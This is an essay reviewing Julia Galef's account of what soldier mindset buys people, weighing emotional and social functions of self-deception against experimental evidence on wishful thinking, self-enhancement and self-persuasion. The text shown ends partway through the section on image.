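# Galef's six functions of soldier mindset: what self-deception buys us

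## What soldier mindset is, and why Galef asks what it protects

Soldier mindset is the common habit of defending what one already believes, or would like to be true, against evidence that threatens it. The name comes from Julia Galef, an American podcaster who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning and decision-making, and was its president until 2016, according to EA Forum's *Julia Galef*. In her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021), she argues for the alternative she calls scout mindset, which is wanting to see things as they are, even when one wishes they were otherwise.

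In soldier mindset, a person who hopes a claim is true asks "Can I believe it?" and looks for a reason to accept it, while a person who hopes it is false asks "Must I believe it?" and looks for a way out. The first test is much easier to pass, because almost any claim has something in its favour and few are beyond all doubt. Foley, in *Julia Galef's "The Scout Mindset"*, credits these two questions to the psychologist Tom Gilovich. A scout asks "Is it true?" of either kind of claim. One of Galef's examples of a scout, retold in Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022), is Georges Picquart, the French officer who worked for years to clear Alfred Dreyfus of treason, though he suffered greatly for it.

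"Scout" and "soldier" describe motives, and the same person has both. In Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021), a podcast interview, Galef agreed that almost everyone is a scout when looking up the address of an appointment, because a wrong answer has immediate consequences and nobody wants the appointment to be somewhere else. In politics, a wrong answer has few immediate consequences for the person who holds it, and people often want a particular answer to be true.

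Galef's metaphor describes an older distinction. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed existing experiments and sorted the motives in them into accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. Galef's scout has an accuracy goal and her soldier a directional one. "Motivated reasoning" without further qualification usually means the soldier's kind.

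Kunda argued that accuracy goals and directional goals both affect reasoning through the memories, rules and strategies people use. People relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes when experimenters told them they would have to justify their judgements. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this warning worked only if it came before people saw the evidence, so the wish to be accurate seems to change how they take evidence in. Directional goals bias the search for memories and rules toward the conclusion a person wants. A student who wants to believe she will do well may recall more of her successes than her failures, build a theory about why her character suits academic work, and think she has judged fairly. If her belief is false or overconfident, this is self-deception, since she does not notice that she believes it because she wants to.

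Kunda describes two limits on what motivation can do that matter for Galef's advice. People can reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that looks reasonable, and they often have to accept one they dislike when the arguments for it are strong. Wanting to be right doesn't always help either. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to useless information than others did, apparently because they thought harder about all of it. Galef says in the interview that a scout needs sound methods as well as the right motive.

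### Chesterton's fence and the six functions

Galef asks what soldier mindset is for before advising anyone to give it up. Knowt's *What the Soldier Is Protecting*, a set of study notes on her second chapter, explains that she borrows this rule from a 1929 essay by the British writer G. K. Chesterton. In the essay, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to tear it down. Chesterton advises refusing permission until the reformer can explain why somebody built it, because only then can anyone judge whether the reason still holds.

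Galef's explanation has six parts, which overlap. The first three are emotional and the rest social.

- Comfort: the belief spares its holder an unpleasant emotion, such as fear or regret.
- Self-esteem: the belief lets its holder feel good about himself or herself.
- Morale: the belief helps its holder take on something hard and keep going.
- Persuasion: believing a claim makes it easier to convince other people of it.
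- Image: the belief makes its holder look good to others.
- Belonging: the belief keeps its holder in good standing with a group.

Each of the six is a function in the sense that the belief brings the benefit whether or not it is true, and that the benefit helps explain why the person holds it. People often also assume that the belief does more good than harm, which is a separate claim. Suppose a founder is certain that her company will succeed. Her certainty may well get her through bad weeks, but that may not be why she is certain. She may never have heard how many start-ups fail. Even if the benefit does explain her belief, the belief may still harm her overall, for instance by leading her to stake her savings on the company.

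Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that a belief helps, researchers must compare people who hold it with similar people who don't. To show that the help explains the belief, they must change what people want without changing what they know. Wants and knowledge are hard to separate. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the whole body of research on motivated reasoning without mentioning motives, arguing that people drew flattering conclusions because their earlier experience made those conclusions plausible. To show that a belief does more good than harm, researchers must also count the harms, including those that appear years later.

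### Galef's argument

Galef grants the benefits. Her quarrel is with the price, and the argument, which runs from her second chapter through the middle of the book, goes like this:

1. Soldier mindset brings real emotional and social benefits.
2. It costs judgement, and people need judgement to make good decisions.
3. People misjudge this trade, and systematically choose too much soldier mindset.
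4. Most of the benefits are available without false beliefs.
5. So most people would do better to be scouts more often than they are.

Galef's third chapter gives four reasons for thinking that people misjudge the trade. The best known is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what happens soon. People feel good at once when they convince themselves they were right, while admitting a mistake hurts now and helps later, when they avoid repeating it. People also underrate habit. Each small act of honesty makes the next one easier, but the gain is too gradual to notice. They also overlook the ripple effects of self-deception. Galef imagines a man who overrates his own charm. To explain why women turn him down, he decides that women are shallow, and when people tell him otherwise, he decides that they are lying. Finally, people exaggerate how much honesty will hurt them socially.

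Galef concludes only that people use scout mindset too little. She says outright that she cannot promise it will help in any given situation.

### Caplan's challenge: where error is cheap

If people already deceived themselves only where it did them little harm, advice to do it less would leave them worse off. The economist Bryan Caplan holds something close to this view and calls it rational irrationality. The phrase plays on two senses of "rational": epistemic rationality, which is forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality, which is getting what one wants. A person might get more of what they want by giving up some accuracy in their beliefs.

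Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, treats false beliefs as things people buy because they comfort, flatter or excite. The price is the wealth a person loses by acting on the belief, and people buy less as it rises. On Caplan's account, people believe what feels best, watch for questions on which a mistake would hurt them, and think harder about those, so they need not work out the truth first and then discard it. His students get angry when he tells them that excessive wages cause unemployment, yet none of them asks for a million dollars on a job application. Stalin let a crank, Trofim Lysenko, take over Soviet genetics, but left the physicists alone because he wanted the atomic bomb. An offer to bet has the same effect on a smaller scale, making people who were sure a minute ago start to reconsider.

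Voting is the case where the price is lowest. Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, works through an example. Suppose that tariffs would leave every voter $1,000 worse off, and that each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that tariffs help. The belief costs a voter money only if that voter's single ballot decides the election, which happens with probability *p*. Holding it therefore pays whenever

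10 − 1,000*p* > 0,

that is, whenever *p* is below 1 percent. With millions of voters *p* is close to zero. Everyone does well to hold the belief, the tariffs pass, and everyone ends up $990 poorer. No voter could have prevented this by thinking more carefully alone.

The arithmetic shows that self-deception can benefit voters, but not that their errors are self-deception. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), Jeffrey Friedman objected that Caplan assumes economic arguments are so well known and so plausible that only wilfulness could explain rejecting them, when voters may simply not know them. Caplan replied that ignorance should produce scattered errors and modest confidence, whereas voters err in the same direction and with great certainty. He cites a survey that put identical questions to 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans and found significant differences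 on 34 of 37. Random error can't explain that result, but people might share an error because the same everyday experience misleads them all, so Friedman's objection keeps some force. *Myth of the Rational Academic* quotes a different objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why voters aren't more deluded about politics if delusion does them no harm. Many people believe in astrology, for example, but few demand that governments use it.

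In the interview, Galef concedes that true beliefs about politics bring a person no direct benefit. But she rejects the idea that evolution left people good at choosing when to deceive themselves, and her main evidence is present bias. Her objection challenges the assumption behind Caplan's model that people have, at some level, a roughly correct idea of how much their false beliefs harm them. Kunda's findings lend Galef some support, because people who don't notice that their wishes are steering their memory are badly placed to estimate the harm. As Caplan's model requires, people can recognize the stakes of a bet or a job application, but they are much less likely to notice the gradual harm of overrating their own charm.

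Present bias is irrelevant to voting, though, because a voter's errors harm other people, not the voter's future self. That leaves habit and ripple effects. Galef says that admitting a mistake about politics is practice for admitting one about a business plan or a relationship. Perhaps it is, but Caplan's cases suggest otherwise, since his students and Stalin were careless about one subject and stayed sharp on another. The real disagreement is over whether carelessness spreads, and examples cannot settle that. On present evidence, Galef's argument is stronger for private life, where the harm is delayed and easy to miss, and Caplan's is stronger for remote questions such as tariffs. Voters still have a moral reason to be scouts, since their errors hurt everyone else, but Galef deliberately built her case on self-interest. The blogger Winton Bates suspects that this is why she resists Caplan.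 If she accepted that his view applies widely, she would have to appeal to her readers' citizenship or love of truth.

Galef also argues from history that human instincts developed in a world where people had little choice about their work, their neighbours or their way of life, and where getting along mattered more than seeing clearly. People now have far more to decide, so accuracy is more useful, and instincts that undervalue it are out of date. "More and more, it's a scout's world now," she writes. Bates doubts the contrast, because hunter-gatherers looking for food had every reason to want accurate maps. That is true, but Galef would expect people to be scouts about food anyway. Her claim is about large choices, such as whom to live among and what work to do, which earlier people mostly could not make. It is plausible, though it is based on a broad picture of the past rather than on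 any measurement.

### What reviewers object to

In *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, a review for the economics site Econlib, Arnold Kling argues that self-doubt may serve an individual well, but that a society that rewards loyalty and stifles dissent outlasts one that does not. If he is right, this helps explain why soldier mindset persists, but it doesn't make soldier mindset good for the individual, whom Galef is advising. It also suggests that groups will keep punishing scouts, which bears on Galef's claim that people exaggerate the social costs of being one.

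The essayist Freddie deBoer likes the book's content but dislikes much else about it. He points out that most of the language about beliefs that Galef calls "military", such as "deep-rooted" and "solid foundations", has no connection with soldiers. He is right, but Kunda's distinction stands without any metaphor. He also finds the tone condescending, which is a matter of taste. His serious doubt is whether people can think their way out of bad thinking at all, since years of popular books on bias have not made people visibly more rational. That is only his impression, but Galef would accept part of his argument. She says her years of running workshops taught her that knowing about biases does little for people who lack the motive to apply that knowledge to themselves. She wrote the book to work on that motive, and whether a book can do so remains open.

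A related complaint is that it is too easy to tell people to hold true beliefs and feel good anyway. Galef answers that people accept the first consolation they think of, and could find an honest one if they looked a little longer. Critics can fairly reply that many people lack the steadiness to keep looking, especially when they need consoling.

Other readers wanted Galef to say more about when soldier mindset is the better choice. They mention people with depression, debaters who argue best when they believe their side, and a climber whose only way off a ledge is to jump. The climber needs accuracy to decide whether to jump, but after that, doubt can only make the jump worse. Galef responds that deciding and doing are rarely so separate. This is a good answer for a company that must keep reconsidering its plans over several years, but a poor one for the climber. The exception doesn't contradict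 her conclusion, since she never claims that everyone should be a scout all the time, but she gives no rule for the exceptions.

Most of these disputes lead back to the claim that the benefits are available without false beliefs. If that is true, it matters much less whether people judge the trade well, because they need not make it. An honest substitute is a way of getting the same benefit without believing anything false. Galef offers different substitutes for different functions, and they are not equally convincing. Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *The Scout Mindset*, finds that her chapter on morale mostly argues against self-deceptive motivation, and he doubts that the liberating effect of truth-seeking can replace it. He also reads her as warning against the need to belong more than offering a way to meet it. Noticing a silver lining may console someone who has lost a job, but it will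 not keep a doubter welcome in a strict congregation, so the claim has to be tested separately for each function.

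## Comfort, self-esteem and morale: the emotional functions

Suppose a student fails an exam. If she tells herself that the course was pointless, the belief comforts her by making the failure hurt less. If she decides that exams only measure skill at taking exams, she can still think she is intelligent, which protects her self-esteem. If she convinces herself that she is bound to pass the resit, the belief keeps up her morale and she goes back to studying. These benefits can conflict, since a student who thinks the course is pointless has little reason to study for the resit.

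### Comfort

People often comfort themselves by changing their minds about what they wanted. In Aesop's fable, a fox decides the grapes he can't reach must be sour. In one of Galef's modern versions, listed on Knowt, a person who hears nothing after a first date decides the date was a bore.

Galef also describes "sweet lemons", where people who can't get rid of something unpleasant decide that it is good for them. In 1856 an obstetrician argued that God had wisely given women the pains of labour to help them grow spiritually. The Scottish doctor James Young Simpson had been giving women chloroform in labour since 1847, so Knowt is not quite right to explain the argument by the lack of any medical way to avoid the pain. A belief that reconciles people to pain may do little harm while the pain is unavoidable, but it gives them a reason to refuse a remedy once one exists. Galef thinks people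 still reason this way about ageing and death. She cites Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush and suggested that mortality might be a blessing because it makes love possible.

Giving up hope can be comforting too. A student who concludes that a hard class is pointless feels better at once, because she can stop trying. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg notes that people talk about fate or say things are out of their control when they want to avoid the stress of preparing for an earthquake.

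Such stories can't show that a wish for comfort produced the belief, since some dates are boring and Kass may be right about death. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by changing what people had to fear while keeping the evidence the same. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, and in other rounds a right tilt did. Their answers didn't affect the chance of a shock, and accurate answers earned money. People identified 72.3 percent of the safe patterns correctly and 68.6 percent of the threatening ones. Their confidence shifted in the same direction, although they earned more by reporting it truthfully.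 Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. Across all four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1 percent for safe patterns and 69.8 percent for threatening ones.

The experiments also tested whether people trade comfort against accuracy. In the model that Engelmann and colleagues used, the amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much the person suffers from dread, q is the chance of a shock after a threatening pattern, Z is how bad the shock is, and M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is to believe something against the evidence, and it rises as the evidence gets clearer. So wishful thinking should grow with the threat and shrink when the evidence is clear or the prize is large.

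Clearer patterns reduced wishful thinking in every experiment. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but had no significant effect on their wishful thinking. Raising the prize, by as much as two hundred times, did not reduce it in the first three experiments. This fits poorly with Caplan's view that people give up their errors as they stand to lose more from them. The fourth experiment fits it better. People had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and a bigger prize did reduce wishful thinking among those who worked harder and became more accurate. A financial incentive to be accurate seems to help when people can respond by looking again.

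A fifth experiment, with 600 people, found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains, where people were slightly pessimistic. This fits the idea that people are escaping dread. The more anxious participants did more wishful thinking, but the experiment doesn't show that it brought them relief, which is an assumption of the model. In *Making the future too bright* (2024), a University of Amsterdam news item, Engelmann calls wishful thinking important for coping with anxiety. The item also includes a warning about people who avoid medical help because they think everything will be fine.

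Galef's honest substitutes for comfort include making a plan and noticing real silver linings. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* quotes her example of a plan. She had been inconsiderate to a friend and spent a week telling herself that the friend hadn't noticed or had already forgiven her. Then she asked herself how she would apologize if she had to. After drafting an apology in her head and finding that she could bear to deliver it, she could see that she owed one. The plan made the truth less frightening, so she had less need to deny it. A plan can also reduce the need for comforting pessimism, since a family that has bolted its shelves to the wall has less need to believe in fate.

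Noticing a silver lining means admitting that something bad has happened. Somebody who has lost a job can be glad of the free afternoons without claiming that the job was terrible. *Book Review*, a summary on the discussion site The Motte, retells a more extreme example from Galef's chapter. Steven Callahan was drifting alone in the Atlantic, about 1,800 miles from the Caribbean, and needed to judge his chances accurately to decide whether to fire a flare at a distant ship or save it for a nearer one. He kept despair away by counting his blessings and reminding himself that he was doing everything he could.

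These cases show that honest comfort is possible even in terrible conditions, but not how often it is enough. Sometimes nothing can be done about bad news, so making a plan isn't an option. Engelmann's results raise a smaller doubt, since lowering the stakes calmed people without making them much more accurate. But his participants had no control over what happened to them, whereas a plan gives people control.

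### Self-esteem

Self-deception protects self-esteem when the unwelcome fact is about oneself. A man with little money attributes this to his integrity, and a woman with few friends decides that people find her intimidating. Successful people have self-esteem to protect too. When the economist Robert Frank wrote in the *New York Times* that luck plays a part in success, the television commentator Stuart Varney took it as a personal insult, because he had come to America with nothing. Psychologists call this self-enhancement, which Sedikides and Gregg (2008) describe as "taking a tendentiously favorable view of oneself".

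People can also guard their self-esteem by thinking badly of themselves. Someone who already assumes that others find her unattractive won't be shocked to learn that they do. Psychologists call this self-protection, and the YouTuber Natalie Wynn calls it "masochistic epistemology". It makes sense to expect little if disappointment lowers well-being more than a pleasant surprise raises it. According to *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being*, people who turned out less satisfied with life than they had expected tended to have lower well-being afterwards, while people who beat their expectations had no matching gain.

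Galef also cites a late-1990s study of college students, in which those whose grades kept falling short of their expectations came to think that grades weren't very important. The study is very probably by the psychologists Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer. In Science News' *Self-illusions come back to bite students*, Robins suggests that students with inflated views of themselves stay engaged until their results threaten those views, then withdraw emotionally. He and Beer concluded that in academic life the long-term harm of such illusions outweighs the short-term benefits. A student may have good reasons to decide that grades matter less than she thought, but the conclusion is suspicious when the students who reach it are the ones who need its comfort.

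### Do illusions about oneself make people happier?

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, made the classic argument that positive illusions support mental health. They argued that normal people overrate themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too much of the future, and that these illusions seem to help them be happy and care about others. This contradicted the view of many psychologists that mental health requires seeing oneself accurately. C. Randall Colvin and Jack Block disputed both the logic and the evidence in 1994. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, answered that other researchers had misunderstood how to apply their model.

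Galef calls the research linking self-deception to happiness "fatally flawed", though she adds that self-deception clearly can make people happy. To tell whether people overrate themselves, a researcher needs to know how good they actually are, and most studies never measured that. They counted people as self-enhancers if they rated themselves above average or scored high on a test of narcissism, but some people who rate themselves above average are right. People who overrate their talents may also overrate their happiness.

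Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, pooled 299 samples, totaling 126,916 people, to find out how much these flaws matter. In the 237 samples where people reported their own well-being, the correlation between self-enhancement and well-being was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Of those samples, 222 measured self-enhancement by self-report alone, which fits Galef's complaint. In the 25 that had an outside benchmark, such as an intelligence test to compare with people's ratings of their own intelligence, the correlation was 0.20. It was 0.12 when friends, relatives or professionals judged people's well-being, and 0.25 in six studies where the judges were mental health experts.

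Dufner and colleagues also found a flaw in some studies that biases the results against Taylor and Brown. These studies measured self-enhancement by subtracting friends' ratings of a person from the person's own rating, then asked the same friends how well adjusted the person was. Friends who think poorly of someone tend to rate them low on everything, which makes the person look both more deluded and less well adjusted. The method therefore produces a negative correlation between self-enhancement and adjustment even if the two are unrelated. The three studies that used it found an average correlation of −0.17.

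So the association has held up better than Galef's phrase suggests, but it is small. The correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 percent of the differences between people. The review left out children and people with clinical disorders.

It is less clear that the illusion itself makes people happier. If two people are equally intelligent, and one rates her intelligence higher and is happier, she may be happier because she overrates herself or because she thinks well of herself, which a more intelligent person could do without error. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared these explanations in five studies with 2,823 people. For most of their measures, how highly people rated themselves predicted adjustment best, though the error itself mattered for a few. They found little support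 for the view that accuracy is beneficial in itself.

The findings for financial forecasts are different. Every year from 1991 to 2009, the British Household Panel Survey asked people whether they expected to be better or worse off in a year's time, and how their finances had actually changed over the past year. In *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, De Meza and Dawson (2020) used the answers of 1,601 people to calculate each person's average forecasting error. Allowing for how people's finances turned out, the most optimistic had 13.5 percent lower life satisfaction and 11.8 percent more psychological distress than realists. The most pessimistic had 21.8 percent lower life satisfaction and 37.2 percent more distress, which suggests that pessimism is a poor form of self-protection in the long term.

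The title of de Meza and Dawson's paper overstates the case against mild optimism. On their scale of forecast errors, which runs from −2 (extreme pessimism) through 0 (perfect realism) to 2 (extreme optimism), distress was lowest at about 0.27, and the margin of error excludes zero. Life satisfaction peaked at 0.08, which is too close to zero to distinguish from it. Their data fit the old idea that a little optimism is good for people but a lot is bad.

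The two bodies of research may disagree because people's financial forecasts are tested every year, while their flattering views of their own character seldom are. Neither can establish causation. Happiness might make people think well of themselves, although Dufner and colleagues partly answer this with ten studies in which self-enhancement predicted later well-being even after they allowed for well-being at the start. A common cause is harder to rule out. *Self-enhancement and physical health* (2022) cites evidence that the link is partly heritable, as well as studies in which researchers argue that self-enhancement does improve psychological health. De Meza and Dawson adjusted for income, education and personality and found no sign that happier people become better forecasters, but they concede that realism may not be the cause. The correlations do show that moderate self-flattery rarely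 goes with misery, and that it doesn't account for most of the difference between happy and unhappy people.

For self-esteem, Galef suggests noticing and fixing one's flaws, and taking pride in being able to face them. If Humberg and colleagues are right, people with real strengths can get most of the benefit of thinking well of themselves without deceiving themselves. The advice is harder on someone who is mediocre at what she cares about most. She can turn to another goal, which Galef also recommends, but this looks much like what the disappointed students did, unless she would still think the first goal unimportant if she got better at it.

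### Morale

Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of American entrepreneurs in 1988. Respondents typically put their chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third put it at 10 in 10. Knowt compares this with a true success rate of about 1 in 10. That rate fits ambitious technology start-ups, but ordinary small firms do better, so the real gap was probably smaller. Even so, no business is certain to succeed. The survey doesn't show whether confidence kept these people going, because people who overrate their odds are also more likely to start a company.

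The sociologist Nils Brunsson saw something closer to the morale function when he sat in on meetings at a Swedish company in the 1970s. The managers were supposed to decide on projects, but they settled on one option almost immediately and then raised only points in its favour. Brunsson concluded that they were building up the enthusiasm they would need when the project ran into trouble. That enthusiasm is useful if the project is a good one, but the managers had given up the chance to find out whether it was.

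Galef's substitute is to look for a bet worth taking, meaning one that pays on average even though it may well fail. Suppose a founder can stake $100,000 on a venture with a 10 percent chance of bringing in $2 million. On average she gains

0.10 × $2,000,000 − $100,000 = $100,000,

so she can go ahead while expecting to fail, and needs no illusion. If the prize is only $500,000, the same sum gives a loss of $50,000. A founder who believes that her chance is 70 percent will calculate

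0.70 × $500,000 − $100,000 = $250,000

and take the bad bet gladly. Her confidence gets her started on both ventures, and hides the difference between them.

A founder who knows the real odds can also judge how much to stake and when to change course. Intel's executives admitted to each other that they could not beat their Japanese competitors in memory chips, and moved into microprocessors. Galef says luck mostly evens out over many good bets, and a person who could make ten independent bets like the $2 million one would have a 65 percent chance of winning at least once. But that is little comfort to someone who can bet only once. If she stakes her life savings, she has a 90 percent chance of losing them, and she may reasonably refuse.

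Galef's examples are encouraging but weak evidence that people persist just as well when they are realistic about their odds, because lists of successful founders leave out those who knew their odds and gave up. Jeff Bezos told early investors in Amazon that they had a 70 percent chance of losing their money, and Elon Musk put the odds of success for his rocket company SpaceX at less than 10 percent. Alexander adds the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave himself a 20 to 25 percent chance of success, and whom a jury convicted of fraud two years after the review.

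Experiments are more informative. De Meza and Dawson mention some in which making people more optimistic had no significant effect on their performance. Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore reported in 2015 that optimism made people persist longer, but improved their results less than people expected. These findings give some support to Matuschak's doubt about whether truth-seeking can replace self-deceptive motivation in sustaining effort, but much less support to that doubt when it comes to success.

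Longer studies suggest the effort may not last. *Long-Term Costs of Inflated Self-Estimate on Academic Performance among Adolescent Students* followed 308 college students learning a second language for two years. Those who overrated themselves did marginally better on the first assessment and worse on the next two. Their overconfidence may not have caused the decline, but Robins and Beer's students withdrew when their results fell short, which suggests how it could. These studies covered short tasks and college courses, and a founder facing five lean years might need more than an expected value to keep going. But she might also do better to stop. In the $500,000 venture, a false belief that keeps her working another year only adds to her losses.

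## Persuasion, image and belonging: the social functions

A founder who overrates her company's chances may work harder and find it easier to win over investors. Galef's three social functions all resemble the second benefit, because the belief helps its holder by changing how other people respond.

### Persuasion

Galef's example is US President Lyndon Johnson. When he had to convince people of something he didn't necessarily believe, he practised arguing for it passionately until he did. "What convinces is conviction," he used to say. Knowt quotes his press secretary, George Reedy, as saying that Johnson had a "fantastic capacity to persuade himself". The Motte's reviewer, in *Book Review*, wonders whether Johnson really changed people's minds or whether they just let him talk.

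The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves the better to deceive others. von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed the idea into a full theory, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People often gain by deceiving others.
2. The others gain by catching them, so they watch for signs of conscious deception, such as nervousness.
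3. Someone who believes the false claim gives no such signs, and is spared the mental effort of keeping the lie and the truth apart.
4. Natural selection therefore favoured people who deceived themselves when they stood to gain by deceiving others.

One commentary, *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), disputes the second step because research suggests that people are poor at spotting lies. If ordinary liars usually get away with it, they gain little by believing what they say. Defenders of the theory answer that laboratory subjects judge strangers, whereas real liars must fool spouses, recruiters and loan officers. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, objects instead that self-deception may have evolved because it benefits the self-deceiver directly, in which case any help with persuasion is a bonus.

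Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether the prospect of persuading others makes people overconfident, and whether confidence then persuades. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everybody then privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, and accurate estimates earned money. Because half of each group would be in the top two, the true average was 50 percent. People who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0 percent, and the rest averaged 57.8. The difference loses statistical significance if one very pessimistic person among the rest is excluded, but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8 percent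 against 54.4.

To test whether confidence persuades, the experimenters varied it without changing ability. They showed each speaker a ball whose colour was a good sign three times in four for people in the top two and one time in four for everyone else, so some people got encouraging or discouraging news by luck. Each speaker then sat opposite four employers in turn and spoke one sentence, giving their chance of being in the top two. For every percentage point that luck added to a speaker's private confidence, the employers' estimates rose by about 0.32 points. Private confidence still helped after the experimenters accounted for the number the speaker stated, so the speaker's manner must have conveyed some of it.

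In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in detecting lies. Private confidence had no detectable effect on these employers, but a fault in the randomization makes this result hard to interpret.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people grew more confident when they expected to persuade others, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. When they could gather information about their own performance, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. Participants made their case in writing, so readers couldn't see signs of nervousness in their faces. The results support the claim that self-deception helps people persuade, but they don't show that it works by hiding physical signs of lying.

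### Arguing for a side one did not choose

People also come to believe in causes they have to argue for. At debating tournaments, organizers randomly assign speakers to support or oppose a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments and asked them about facts that would help one side or the other. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for instance, they asked whether more than 35 percent of British respondents to a survey thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good.

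Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts, each leaning towards the answer that suited its case. They were also 6 points apart on which side would win most of the debates in other rooms, which their own skill could not affect. An hour of hearing the other side did not reliably narrow either gap, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts, but just as much about which side would win. Across all measures, the average effect was about a fifth of the size found in earlier laboratory studies.

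Debaters whose beliefs before the tournament fit the side they drew got slightly higher marks from the adjudicators, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. The study also cannot show that people persuade themselves in order to persuade others. Debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the gap in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the gap in predictions of who would win. If people forget that they went looking for one side's arguments, that side will seem stronger to them even if they have no wish to believe it.

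Law students show the same tendency. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students after moot courts, which are mock appeals, at four American law schools. The students had spent a median of more than 30 hours on their cases, and they overwhelmingly thought the law favoured their assigned side. But legal writing instructors tended to judge the most confident students to be worse advocates. Baratz (2013) reports in *Attorneys Beware* that these students did significantly worse than those who thought the case was close. Galef's explanation is that they failed to prepare for rebuttals.

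The bias can develop quickly. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued or judged an insider-trading case. In most terms, they had at most 40 minutes between learning their roles and predicting the outcome. More than half of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing against it. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a reason to favour their side.

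Confidence made people more persuasive in Munich but was associated with worse advocacy in the moot courts. These results don't necessarily conflict, partly because only the Munich experimenters varied people's confidence at random. In the moot courts, weaker students may have missed the other side's best arguments, making them both surer of their case and worse at presenting it. The tasks also differed. The Munich employers heard a single sentence and could ask no questions, so they had little to judge except the speaker's number and manner. A moot court tests an argument at length, and an advocate who can't see what is wrong with her case can't defend it well. Debaters also face opponents but have far less time to prepare, and conviction seems to have helped them a little or not at all. The most likely explanation is that conviction helps most when listeners can't check the claim.

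Conviction can also make it harder to reach an agreement. In experiments that Spamann reviews, people playing the parties to a lawsuit overestimated the strength of their own case and then failed to settle. Linda Babcock and colleagues eliminated the problem in 1997 by asking people to write down the weaknesses of their case before they negotiated.

### Confidence without certainty

In her ninth chapter, Galef offers an honest alternative to self-deception as a means of persuasion. She distinguishes epistemic confidence (how sure a person is that a claim is true) from social confidence (how self-assured the person seems), and argues that people mostly respond to social confidence. Benjamin Franklin had plenty of social confidence, yet he trained himself to avoid words like "certainly" and to begin with phrases like "It appears to me at present", because he noticed that people resisted him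 less when he did.

Galef also argues that listeners object to some kinds of doubt more than others. A doctor who says "I've never seen this before" sounds inexperienced, while one who explains why two risk factors are hard to weigh against each other sounds competent, even though she is just as uncertain. Galef advises speakers to show why their uncertainty is justified, offer an informed estimate anyway, and have a plan.

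The Munich experiment partly supports this. A speaker's manner mattered separately from the number they stated, but each extra point that speakers claimed also raised the employers' estimates by nearly 0.3 points. Schwardmann and van der Weele also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred advisers who gave more confident probabilities. Stated certainty does persuade people, at least when nobody can test it, and Galef underrates this.

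It is also unclear how far people can separate a confident manner from confident belief. The Munich speakers' manner followed their private beliefs, and no one tried to teach them a confident manner without the belief. Galef's advice probably works best for claims about the world. An engineer, for example, can say calmly that a bridge design has a 60 percent chance of meeting its budget. Doubts about oneself are harder to keep from showing, and the Munich speakers were making claims about themselves. A job applicant who doubts her ability can still speak with assurance about what she has done. That may be enough for many interviews, but she may lose to a rival who sincerely overrates himself.

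### Image

The economist Robin Hanson compares beliefs to clothes. People dress to keep warm in harsh weather, but to be seen when the weather is mild. Similarly, they want accurate beliefs when a mistake would hurt them, and when it wouldn't, they are free to choose beliefs for the impression they make. This is close to Caplan's rational irrationality, except that the reward comes from an audience.

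In Galef's examples, nihilism makes a person seem edgy, optimism makes them seem likable, and moderation makes them seem mature. A homeowner who opposes a new building nearby may prefer to think they are worried about the environment rather than the value of their house.

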